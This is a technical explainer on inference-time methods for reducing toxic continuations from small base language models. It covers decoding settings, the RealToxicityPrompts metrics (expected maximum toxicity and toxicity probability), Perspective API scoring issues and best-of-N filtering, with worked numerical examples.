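# Inference-time methods for reducing toxic text from small language models, and how to measure them

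## What is a toxic continuation, and what can be changed at inference time?

A language model is a program that takes the opening of a sentence and estimates how likely each item in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. Repeating this step produces a continuation. Some continuations are insults, slurs or threats, even when the opening was harmless. Researchers can make such output rarer by training the model further, which changes its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. They can also use inference-time methods, which leave the weights alone and change what happens during inference, the running of a finished model.

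### How a model builds a continuation

The items in the vocabulary are tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, tens of thousands of them in a typical model. To write a continuation, a program computes the probabilities for the next token, picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole continuation y, with tokens y₁ to y_T after a prompt x, is the product of the steps:

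p(y) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The model gives each possible next token a probability, and a separate step picks one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares this step to throwing a dart at a line of length one. Each token has a segment as long as its probability, and the dart is equally likely to land anywhere on the line. Most of the usual settings change the lengths of the segments before the dart is thrown.

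Suppose the prompt is "The man at the bar was a" and, to keep the arithmetic small, only five tokens can follow it.

| Next token | Model's probability | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| regular | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.320 | 0.474 |
| friend | 0.25 | 0.208 | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| little | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.185 | 0.158 |
| complete | 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.151 | 0.105 |
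| moron | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.107 | 0 |

Plain random sampling uses the model's own probabilities, so it picks "moron" one time in twenty. Temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, which cuts the chance of the insult to less than one in a hundred. A temperature of 2 takes their square roots, which roughly doubles the original chance. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, ranks the tokens and keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. The first three tokens here add up to only 0.85, so the set must also include "complete", and "moron" is excluded. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, whatever their probabilities.

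Beam search looks for the most probable text instead of sampling at random. It carries several partial texts forward at once, extends each by every possible token and keeps the most probable few. With room for two, it would keep "regular" and "friend". If the most likely token after "regular" has probability 0.4 and "of" follows "friend" with probability 0.9, the two-token texts have probabilities of 0.18 and 0.225, so "friend of" wins. Greedy decoding, which always takes the single most probable next token, would have chosen "regular" and missed the more probable text. Beam search does well in translation and summarization, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Tokens*, but it suits open-ended writing poorly because it tends to repeat itself. Sampling is the usual choice for continuations.

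Some decoding methods cut off the tail of the distribution because sampling from the full vocabulary can pick an implausible token, and the model then conditions everything later on that token. Aboulalaâ puts the combined probability of the implausible tokens at a few percent per step. At 3%, the chance of picking at least one in a 20-token continuation is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

Excluding unlikely tokens from sampling can lower or raise toxicity, depending on the prompt. In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 Large (774 million weights) on 5,000 creative-writing prompts. As they raised the top-p threshold, average toxicity stayed level until p reached 0.9, then began to climb, so they infer that toxic tokens sit mostly in the last tenth of the probability. They also report that toxicity rose with larger k in top-k sampling, though their averages for k of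 10, 20 and 40 are almost flat, between 0.206 and 0.216 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 5,000 highly toxic prompts, toxic words were already among the most likely, so narrowing the choice raised toxicity, and beam search raised it markedly. No single setting worked for both kinds of prompt, and Xu and colleagues conclude that tuning these parameters is not enough.

### Base models, and what "small" means

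A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text, with no later training to follow instructions or refuse requests. If a prompt contains an instruction, the model continues it as it would any other text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, attributes the toxicity of base models to this training objective, because they reproduce the patterns in their training data indiscriminately, including abuse. *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) estimates that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training corpus are toxic.

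Instruction-tuned models, which have had the later training, produce less toxic text. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The worst-case toxicity score was 0.84 for the base version and 0.56 for the tuned one on toxic prompts, and 0.35 and 0.22 on non-toxic prompts. The paper's description of its metrics departs from standard usage, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

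There is no agreed limit on how many parameters, or weights, a small model can have. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) tests 26 small models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters, while *Less Is More* (2026), a study of language models inside a mobile app, puts the usual limit at 3 billion. Most of the evidence on inference-time detoxification comes from models at the lower end of this range, namely the GPT-2 family (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters) and newer models such as Llama 3.2 1B.

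Models of this size matter partly because they can run on a laptop or phone, with no provider to screen what goes in and what comes out. A company that serves a large model over the internet can screen both. Hugging Face's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* page gives the few lines of code needed to load the base version. Microsoft Azure's *Llama 3.2 1B* page lists assistant-like chat as a use for the instruction-tuned version and describes the base version as a model for people to adapt. Safety testing can be thin or absent at this scale. For example, *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) describes a 135-million-parameter model built on a single graphics card and warns that the model has had no deployment-grade safety evaluation.

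Small models also take little compute to sample repeatedly, which matters for methods that draw many continuations and discard most of them. Gehman and colleagues needed about 0.2 seconds per continuation with the smallest GPT-2. At that rate, 25 continuations of one prompt take five seconds, and 25 for each of 100,000 prompts take just under six days.

### What counts as toxic

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores a piece of text from 0 to 1. Its developers train it on comments that people have labeled. The standard classifier in this research has been Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service also scores narrower attributes such as insult, profanity, threat and identity attack, but most detoxification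 papers use the general toxicity score.

The version used for the 2020 benchmark was a neural network that Jigsaw had trained on comments from Wikipedia, *The New York Times* and other news sites. Gehman and colleagues report an AUC of 0.97, which means that the network scores a random toxic comment higher than a random non-toxic one 97% of the time. They interpret the score as the probability that a text is toxic and use 0.5 as the threshold for labeling it toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reject that interpretation in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. The service ends on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

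A continuation is toxic if its toxicity score is at least 0.5. Researchers usually score the continuation without its prompt, so "yes, every one of them" would pass as harmless no matter what question came before it.

To compare models, researchers need many prompts of known toxicity, and most use RealToxicityPrompts. Gehman and colleagues built it from OpenWebText, a collection of about 8 million web documents linked to by Reddit users. They split the documents into sentences, dropped any shorter than 64 or longer than 1,024 characters, and scored the rest with Perspective. Toxic sentences are rare on the web, so to include enough of them, they drew 25,000 sentences from each of four equal score bands (0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, and so on), 100,000 in all. They then removed non-English text, split each sentence in half by word count into a prompt and a continuation, and scored the two halves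 separately.

The resulting prompts average about 12 tokens. Of these, 21,744 are toxic and 77,272 are not. Fewer than a quarter are toxic, even though half of the sentences came from the two upper bands, because usually only one half of a toxic sentence is toxic. By subtraction, at least 27,000 of the "non-toxic" prompts, more than a third, are the openings of sentences that scored as toxic when whole. A model that continues them the way the original writers did will often produce toxic text, so failure rates on these prompts should be higher than on ordinary text.

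Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts for which all five untreated models they tested produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more within 25 tries. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. Others were innocuous but ended in an opening quotation mark or partway through a stock phrase, such as "full of".

### The distribution that the methods aim at

Low toxicity alone is an easy goal, since a program that always printed the same polite sentence would reach it. The aim is to remove the toxic continuations and otherwise leave the model as it was. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, write this aim as a conditional probability. In simplified notation, with the prompt left out, the target distribution is

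p(y | constraint) = p(y) · 1[y satisfies the constraint] / Z

The constraint is the property that the output must have, here a non-toxic score. The bracketed term equals 1 if the continuation y has the property and 0 if it does not. Z is the total probability of all acceptable continuations:

Z = Σ p(y) · 1[y satisfies the constraint], summed over every possible y

Dividing by Z makes the remaining probabilities sum to one. Z is the acceptance probability, the chance that one unmodified sample from the model satisfies the constraint.

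In the bar example, suppose "complete" leads to "idiot" with probability 0.6 and to "stranger" with probability 0.4, while "regular", "friend" and "little" never lead to anything toxic. The toxic continuations are "moron", at 0.05, and "complete idiot", at 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06, so Z is 1 − 0.05 − 0.06 = 0.89. Under the target distribution, "regular" rises from 0.45 to 0.506 and "friend" from 0.25 to 0.281. "Regular" is still 1.8 times as likely as "friend", because the target preserves the odds between any two acceptable texts. Among all distributions that never produce a toxic text, the target has the lowest KL divergence from the model (a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another), and that lowest value is −log Z. Removing all toxic text therefore requires almost no change to the model's distribution when Z is near 1, but a large change when Z is 0.01, whatever the method.

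The same target can also guide generation one token at a time. Ahmed and colleagues show that the right probability for a next token v is

p(v | constraint) = p(v) · Z(v) / Z

where Z(v) is the chance that a continuation beginning with v ends up acceptable. For "complete" this gives 0.10 × 0.4 / 0.89, or 0.045, less than half its original probability, although the word itself is harmless. A program can apply the correction only if it knows Z(v), which depends on every way the sentence might go on. With 50,000 tokens and 20 steps there are about 10⁹⁴ ways, so nobody computes the sum directly.

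Some constraints are harder to enforce than others. A program can check for banned words token by token, but toxicity depends on the whole text. In Ahmed and colleagues' example, "he's got some attitude!", no single word is snarky on its own.

### Where a method can step in

The simplest place to intervene is after the model has finished generating. A program samples several complete continuations, scores them with a classifier, and returns the one with the best score or the first that passes. This leaves the generation process unchanged but wastes the text that is discarded.

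A program can also change the token probabilities at each generation step. Token masking sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the others. It takes little computation and needs no classifier while the model runs. Softer methods use a second language model or a classifier to raise or lower the probability of every token, and many of them in effect roughly estimate Z(v).

A method can also change the activations, the lists of numbers the model computes between the input text and the output probabilities. Adding a vector to them, or removing one direction from them, changes the computation that follows. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) tests a recent method of this kind on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models, using the hard prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

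Wang and colleagues also count prompting as an inference-time method. It is less useful here because a base model continues a request for politeness as it would any other text.

Further training, by contrast, changes the model's weights. For example, *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) fine-tunes GPT2-XL and three larger models on text with the toxicity removed. The effect of this training remains when someone copies the model. An inference-time method works only while it is applied, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out.

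## How are worst-case toxicity and the probability of toxic output measured?

A language model's continuations vary from run to run, so a single continuation is weak evidence of how the model usually behaves. Researchers therefore sample several continuations of each prompt, score them all with a classifier and summarize the scores. Most detoxification papers report expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability, which Gehman and colleagues used in their RealToxicityPrompts tests.

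### The two standard metrics

Take n prompts with k continuations each, and write s(i, j) for the toxicity score of continuation j of prompt i. Expected maximum toxicity (EMT) is the highest score for each prompt, averaged over the prompts:

EMT = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ s(i, j)

Toxicity probability (TP) is the share of prompts that produce at least one toxic continuation:

TP = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[maxⱼ s(i, j) ≥ 0.5]

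The bracketed term is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Gehman and colleagues set k to 25 and sampled continuations of up to 20 tokens with temperature 1 and top-p 0.9.

Here is an example with two prompts and k = 4:

| Prompt | Scores of the four continuations | Maximum | Any score of 0.5 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.7 | yes |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.3 | no |

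Expected maximum toxicity is (0.7 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.5, and toxicity probability is 1/2. The mean of all eight scores is only 0.225, and the toxic fraction is only 1/8, since one of the eight continuations is toxic. The toxic fraction is the relevant figure for somebody who will see a single continuation. The name "toxicity probability" is misleading here because it refers to the chance that a batch of k continuations contains a toxic one.

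Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability can rank two methods in opposite orders. With a threshold of 0.5, a toxicity probability of 10% is compatible with any expected maximum from 0.05 to 0.55. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) compared several methods on GPT-2 Large, using 1,199 of the hardest RealToxicityPrompts and k = 3. The paper's own method, TIDE, adjusts the numerical form of the prompt. With TIDE, 0.3% of prompts had a toxic continuation, compared with 6.2% for another method, DeStein. But DeStein had the lower expected maximum, 0.116 against 0.156, because TIDE stops adjusting the prompt as soon as the score drops below 0.5.

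### How the number of continuations changes the result

If every continuation of a prompt has the same chance p of being toxic, independently of the others, the chance of at least one toxic continuation among k is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance per continuation | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 25 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 18% |
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 18% | 40% | 87% |
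| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 93% | over 99.9% |

A model that produces toxic text once in 50 tries has a toxicity probability of 18% at k = 10 and 40% at k = 25. Expected maximum toxicity also rises with k, since adding a continuation can raise the highest score but never lower it.

The formula also makes the same relative improvement look smaller on prompts that are more likely to produce toxic text. Suppose a method halves the chance that each continuation is toxic. If that chance was 0.2%, toxicity probability at k = 25 also halves, from about 5% to 2.5%. If it was 10%, toxicity probability falls only from 93% to 72%.

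Real prompts differ in how often they lead to toxic text, and this variation lowers toxicity probability for a given average rate. A prompt counts only once however many of its continuations are toxic, so toxic output raises the measure less when it is concentrated on a few prompts. Suppose 2% of all continuations are toxic. If every prompt has a 2% rate, toxicity probability at k = 25 is 40%. If half the prompts have a 4% rate and the rest have none, it is 32%. If a tenth of the prompts have a 20% rate and the rest have none, it is 10%.

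*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) shows that the risk of toxic output can vary widely between prompts. The study ran each of 1,000 RealToxicityPrompts 100 times through OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. A classifier based on the language model RoBERTa labeled only 0.6% of the outputs toxic, and most prompts never led to toxic output. That alone is weak evidence of uneven risk, because at a uniform rate of 0.6%, about 55% of prompts would show no toxic output in 100 runs. But one prompt, an unfinished sentence about what "Hillary might just be", led to toxic output in 19 of 100 runs, which a uniform rate cannot plausibly explain. At k = 25, that prompt would almost always count as a failure. The risky prompts also differ between models. An opening about a "band of merry Trump-" led to toxic text in 27 of 100 runs of Llama 3.1 8B but only 3 of 100 runs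 of OLMo.

Both effects help explain two figures for GPT-2 Small that seem to conflict. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) sampled one continuation per prompt and found that 4.2% were toxic. Gehman and colleagues (2020) found that 48% of non-toxic prompts produced toxic text within 25 tries. If every prompt had a 4.2% rate, 66% would produce toxic text at k = 25. The measured 48% is lower than the formula predicts, as expected if the rate varies between prompts.

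The comparison is rough, because Surana and colleagues call their prompts non-toxic but describe a subset that included some toxic ones. Over all the 2020 prompts, toxic and non-toxic, the failure rate was about 57%, still below 66%. The two teams also used different versions of Perspective, and later versions tend to give lower scores.

A published toxicity probability sets a lower bound on the average rate of toxic continuations. A toxicity probability of 48% at k = 25, for example, means the average rate is at least 2.6%. The average is 2.6% if every prompt has the same rate and higher if the rates differ, but the metric alone is not enough to calculate how much higher.

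### Rates for unmodified models

Gehman and colleagues measured five untreated models in 2020, including CTRL, which uses a tag to set the kind of text it generates. They ran CTRL with tags for web text and for Wikipedia.

| Model | Parameters | EMT, toxic prompts | EMT, non-toxic prompts | TP, toxic prompts | TP, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 117 million | 0.78 | 0.58 | 90% | 60% |
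| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 0.75 | 0.51 | 88% | 48% |
| CTRL, web text | 1.63 billion | 0.73 | 0.52 | 85% | 50% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia | 1.63 billion | 0.71 | 0.49 | 82% | 44% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.75 | 0.52 | 87% | 50% |

These figures come from a version of Perspective that Jigsaw has since replaced. The comparison between models is still informative because one team scored them all in the same way. GPT-3 has about 1,400 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small, but its results were nearly identical. Gehman and colleagues suggest that this may be because GPT-3's training data was designed to resemble GPT-2's.

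They also tested the models without a prompt, giving each only the start-of-text marker, and generated a pool of 10,000 continuations per model. To estimate the expected maximum for n continuations, they drew n at random from the pool, with replacement, and recorded the highest score. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. This procedure, called a bootstrap, gives an estimate for every n up to 10,000 without generating new text. With 100 continuations, GPT-2's expected maximum was 0.65, and all five models passed 0.5. Most passed 0.9 within 1,000 continuations.

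Bootstrap estimates of worst-case toxicity cannot exceed the score of the most toxic text in the pool. Even a draw of 10,000 texts misses that text 37% of the time, so the estimates are least reliable at the largest n. Measuring toxic output too rare to appear in the pool requires other methods.

Without a prompt, all continuations come from a single distribution, so the formula for k applies without correction for variation. GPT-2's unprompted toxicity probability was 33% at k = 25, which implies that 1.6% of its continuations were toxic. At k = 100, the same rate would give a toxicity probability of 80%.

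Cleaner training data reduces toxicity less when the model is given a prompt. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a web collection in which 0.6% of documents are toxic, compared with 4.3% in GPT-2's corpus. Without a prompt, the model's toxicity probability was 16%, half of GPT-2's. On RealToxicityPrompts, its toxicity probability was 87% for toxic prompts and 44% for non-toxic ones, almost the same as GPT-2's.

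Newer measurements cover newer models but follow different protocols. Zhang and colleagues tested the base versions of Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with prompts from the DecodingTrust test suite, and found toxicity probabilities of 98% to 99.5% on toxic prompts and 20% to 22% on non-toxic ones. These figures make sense only as shares of prompts, though the paper describes them as average scores. Llama's average score could not be 98.75% when its expected maximum was 0.84. The gap between toxic and non-toxic prompts is much wider than in 2020, but the different prompts and Perspective version could explain that.

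Saglam and Kalogerias found that GPT-2 Large produced toxic text within three tries for 63.9% of the hardest prompts, at a temperature of 0.1. OLMo's rate of 0.6% and GPT-2 Small's rate of 4.2% come from different classifiers, so they are not directly comparable. These results confirm that recent base models still produce toxic text, especially after toxic prompts, but they do not show whether small base models have improved since 2020.

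### A higher score means more certainty

A Perspective score estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. Perspective's developers calibrated the scores with isotonic regression, which adjusts the raw scores so that about 70% of texts scored 0.7 are toxic. Welbl and colleagues point out that a text scored 0.7 is therefore not necessarily more severe than one scored 0.5; the classifier is only more certain that it is toxic. For example, a crude but harmless swearword could score 0.95 and a veiled threat 0.4.

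Expected maximum toxicity is the classifier's confidence that a prompt's highest-scoring continuation is toxic, averaged over prompts. A method that lowers it from 0.75 to 0.5 may have made the insults milder or replaced them with ones that are harder to recognize.

Whether a score can be read as a probability depends on the collection the text comes from. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalized the scores on a data set that was half toxic, a balance that no real collection of text has. On that data set, a score of 0.9 means a 90% probability that a text is toxic. If only 4% of a model's continuations are toxic, and the classifier otherwise performs as it did on the balanced set, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 27%, and a score of 0.5 corresponds to 4%.

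Taking the maximum also accumulates the classifier's mistakes. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless continuations, a model that never produces anything toxic will have a measured toxicity probability of 22% at k = 25 and a toxic fraction of 1%.

### Less variety can look like less toxicity

Both standard metrics depend on how much a prompt's continuations differ from one another. If each continuation has a 10% chance of scoring 0.8 for toxicity and otherwise scores 0.1, the mean score is 0.17. With 25 independent continuations, the expected maximum is 0.75 and the toxicity probability is 93%. If a method makes the model pick one continuation at random, with the same odds, and repeat it 25 times, the expected maximum drops to 0.17 and the toxicity probability to 10%. The mean is still 0.17, and a user who sees one continuation faces the same risk as before.

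No real method is that extreme, but many narrow the choice of tokens, as does a low temperature. When Saglam and Kalogerias tested GPT-2 Large at temperature 0.1, the expected maximum toxicity over three continuations was 0.591 and the mean was 0.495. Near-duplicate continuations would be expected to produce such a small gap, but the test did not isolate the effect of variety, and the gap would be modest anyway with only three continuations.

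Repetition does not change the expected values of the mean score and the toxic fraction, so these measures reveal the problem. If a method sharply reduces the maximum but barely reduces the mean, the continuations have probably become more alike.

### When two results are comparable

Results with different values of k are not comparable as they stand, but a researcher who has the individual scores can often convert them. If m of a prompt's k continuations are toxic, the chance that a random selection of k′ of them includes at least one toxic text is

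1 − C(k − m, k′) / C(k, k′)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 3 toxic continuations out of 25, a selection of 10 includes at least one of them 80% of the time. Averaging this over the prompts gives the toxicity probability at k = 10. The conversion works only downwards, from a larger k to a smaller one.

Length matters too, since a longer continuation gives the model more chances to produce something toxic. Welbl and colleagues found that 20 tokens can be too few for a sound judgment. Cutting text at a fixed number of tokens can also split the last word, turning "assistant" into an insult. They repeated their evaluation with longer samples, removing unfinished sentences from the end, and found similar overall results. For very long samples, Perspective scores only the first 501 characters, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

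Thresholds differ between papers and sometimes within one. Gehman and colleagues define toxic text as scoring at least 0.5, but their code requires a score above 0.5, a discrepancy that Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. It affects only texts that score exactly 0.5. A threshold of 0.7 makes a much bigger difference, and Hartmann and colleagues report that researchers often use such thresholds without stating them.

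The classifier can change without notice. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, they found 11,676 toxic prompts, down from 21,744, because Jigsaw had retrained Perspective. The number of full sentences in the top score band fell from 25,000 to about 5,200.

The new scores also changed the order of models. HELM, a public benchmark, had ranked 37 models on toxicity using five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored text, less than six months after HELM began, the toxic fraction changed for 13 models and the rank changed for 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd as its toxic fraction fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Detoxification research has the same problem because researchers often copy older methods' results from earlier papers and score only their own output. For UDDIA, a method published a few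 months before the study, the expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236 when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same continuations.

Rescoring only the continuations introduces another error, because about 10,000 prompts that the old version of Perspective labeled toxic are non-toxic under the new one. If researchers keep the old labels, those milder prompts stay in the toxic group and make every model look safer. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore advise scoring the prompts and continuations at the same time.

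After 2026, nobody will be able to rescore old and new text with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets as a fixed reference. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights. Such classifiers can be rerun later on both old and new text, but their results will not be comparable with published Perspective scores.

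Sampling error also limits comparison. A toxicity probability of 48% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points with 1,000 prompts and about 10 with 100. Generating more continuations per prompt cannot make up for having few prompts, because the final average is taken over prompts.

### Other summaries of the same scores

Several other statistics describe the bad end of the distribution. The table applies them to the eight scores from the example above.

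| Summary | Value in the example | Tends to rise with more continuations? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum toxicity | 0.5 | yes |
| Toxicity probability | 0.5 | yes |
| Mean score | 0.225 | no |
| Toxic fraction, or toxic ratio | 0.125 | no |
| Highest score in the whole test | 0.7 | yes |
| Mean of the two worst scores | 0.5 | yes |
| Mean of the worst half of the scores | 0.35 | no |

The highest score in a whole test is a poor guide to progress because it depends on a single text. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, fine-tuned instruction-tuned models to reduce toxicity and tested them on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of mostly implicit hate speech. For Llama 3.2 3B, the toxic ratio fell from 33.7% to 8.0%, but the highest score fell only from 0.944 to 0.902. The mean of the 50 worst scores, which still measures extreme output but depends less on any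 single text, fell from 0.864 to 0.666.

Averaging a fixed number of the worst texts makes the result depend on the size of the test. The 50 worst outputs are 1.25% of a test with 4,000 outputs but 12.5% of one with 400. Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, avoids this by averaging a fixed share of the scores, such as the worst 1%. More continuations make the estimate more precise without pushing it upwards, so results with different k are comparable if everything else is the same. Unlike expected maximum toxicity, it pools all the continuations, so a handful of very risky prompts can supply most of the worst 1%. This makes it more useful for finding extreme failures than for judging how many prompts are affected.

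*QuEst* (2025) applies quantile-based measures, a family that includes conditional value at risk, to the toxicity of instruction-tuned models. It uses two language models to judge toxicity, an expensive one with 70 billion parameters and a cheap one with 8 billion, to study the trade-off between cost and accuracy. It avoids Llama Guard, a model built to detect unsafe text, because that model's scores cluster at the extremes, so a tail average hardly distinguishes one flagged text from another.

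### Fluency and variety

Low toxicity alone is easy to reach, even with nonsense, so papers pair toxicity metrics with measures of quality. The usual one is perplexity. For a continuation of T tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

where q is the probability that a reference model gives each token. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 have a perplexity of 4, the same as if the reference model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens every time. Lower values mean more predictable text.

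Researchers use perplexity in two ways that are easy to confuse. Gehman and colleagues measured how well each modified model predicts existing web text. GPT-2 scored 18.04, and a version with further training on non-toxic text scored 18.57, so the training did little damage to the model's predictions. Saglam and Kalogerias measured how well a larger model from the same family predicts the generated continuations, and GPT-2 Large scored 4.13. The score is low because, at a temperature of 0.1, GPT-2 Large nearly always picks its most probable tokens, which another model of the same family can easily predict. It does not show that the output is better than human writing.

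Low perplexity therefore doesn't prove that text is good, and perplexity can rise without the text getting worse. After a toxic prompt, the most predictable continuation may well be toxic, and a fluent, harmless alternative will have a higher perplexity. GPT-2 predicted non-toxic web text less accurately, with a perplexity of 20.25 on the non-toxic part of the test set. Mean perplexity can also hide a few garbled continuations, or be dominated by them if their perplexity runs into the thousands. Reporting the median alongside the mean helps.

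A separate metric, the distinct n-gram score, measures variety. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and the score is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number. "You are late you are late" has six words, three of them different, so its distinct 1-gram score is 0.5. It has five 2-grams, three of them different ("you are", "are late" and "late you"), so its distinct 2-gram score is 0.6.

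The score should be calculated over all the continuations of a prompt together. If a model gives the same 20-word sentence 25 times, and no word repeats within the sentence, each copy has a perfect distinct 1-gram score of 1, but the 25 copies together score 20 out of 500, or 0.04. Because common words recur, longer or more numerous continuations lower the score even when the model is working normally. The score must therefore be compared with the unmodified model's score at the same continuation length and number of continuations (k).

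Perplexity and distinct n-grams each detect a failure that the other misses. Repetitive text has low perplexity but few distinct n-grams, while random words have many distinct n-grams but very high perplexity. If the unmodified model rarely produces toxic output, a method that closely approximates the target distribution should leave both measures near that model's values.

### What a paper must report

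A reader can interpret a toxicity result, and compare it with another, only if the paper gives the following:

- the exact model, and whether it is a base or an instruction-tuned version
- the source and number of the prompts, with separate results for toxic and non-toxic ones, and the classifier version that sorted them
- the number of continuations per prompt, their length, the treatment of unfinished words, and the temperature and other sampling settings
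- the evaluation classifier, meaning the one that scores the finished text, with its version and the date of scoring
- whether the method also consulted that classifier while generating or choosing text
- the threshold for calling a text toxic
- the mean score and toxic fraction beside the expected maximum and toxicity probability, with margins of error
- the same figures for the unmodified model, sampled with the same settings and scored at the same time
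- perplexity, with the name of the reference model, and distinct n-grams over all the continuations of a prompt
- the continuations themselves and their individual scores, so that others can rescore them or compute the metrics for a smaller k

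## How far does generating several continuations and keeping the least toxic one help?

Best-of-N, also called reranking, chooses among finished continuations in three steps:

1. The program samples N complete continuations of the prompt, independently and with the usual settings.
2. The steering classifier gives each one a toxicity score.
3. The program returns the continuation with the lowest score.

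A common variant is to score each continuation as soon as the model finishes it and return the first one that scores below a threshold, without generating the rest. If none of the N continuations scores below the threshold, the program returns the lowest-scoring one. Neither version needs the model's weights or token probabilities, so both work with any model that generates text.

### A filter with four attempts

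Welbl and colleagues tested the early-stopping variant on their 1.4-billion-parameter model, with up to four attempts per output. For the steering classifier, they fine-tuned the language model BERT on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with human toxicity ratings. The classifier reached 96.8% accuracy on held-out comments. A sample passed only if its BERT score was below 0.01, much stricter than the usual 0.5. The evaluation classifier was Perspective, which played no part in the filtering.

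They produced 25 filtered outputs per prompt, which could take up to 100 samples. The table also includes their test with longer continuations, of up to 100 tokens.

| Prompts | Maximum length | EMT, unfiltered | EMT, filtered | TP, unfiltered | TP, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | 20 tokens | 0.47 | 0.25 | 44% | 5% |
| Toxic | 20 tokens | 0.72 | 0.42 | 87% | 31% |
| None | 20 tokens | 0.35 | 0.21 | 16% | 1% |
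| Non-toxic | 100 tokens | 0.43 | 0.19 | 37% | 2% |
| Toxic | 100 tokens | 0.70 | 0.42 | 86% | 29% |
| None | 100 tokens | 0.30 | 0.14 | 12% | 0% |

These are large reductions for such a simple method. PPLM, which adjusts the model's activations during generation, was the most effective decoding method in the 2020 RealToxicityPrompts tests, but its toxicity probabilities were still 76% on toxic prompts and 25% on non-toxic ones. A new model trained on only the cleanest 22% of the documents had probabilities of 41% and 17%, and adding the filter to that model lowered these to 8% and 1%. Human raters also found the filtered text less toxic, though they disagreed with many of the high Perspective scores that remained.

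### Why toxic prompts are harder

Suppose the samples are independent, each has probability p of being toxic, and the steering classifier never makes a mistake. Best-of-N then returns toxic text only if all N samples are toxic, which has probability pᴺ. Over k outputs, the chance of at least one toxic text is

1 − (1 − pᴺ)ᵏ

| Chance that one sample is toxic | Toxic outputs with best-of-4 | TP at k = 25, unfiltered | TP at k = 25, best-of-4 | N needed for a TP below 5% |
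|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.00002% | 40% | 0.0004% | 2 |
| 10% | 0.01% | 93% | 0.2% | 3 |
| 30% | 0.8% | over 99.9% | 18% | 6 |
| 50% | 6% | over 99.9% | 80% | 9 |
| 80% | 41% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 28 |

Keeping the least toxic of four continuations nearly eliminates toxic output when 2% or 10% of single continuations are toxic. When 80% are toxic, it lowers the toxic fraction to 41%, but a batch of 25 outputs chosen this way will still almost certainly contain a toxic one. Toxicity probability, the chance that a batch contains at least one toxic output, would therefore show almost no improvement.

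The filter in the experiment did much worse than this calculation predicts. If every non-toxic prompt had the same rate of toxic continuations, a toxicity probability of 44% would mean that 2.3% of continuations were toxic. With four attempts and a perfect classifier, fewer than one prompt in 100,000 would then fail, but 5% failed in the experiment.

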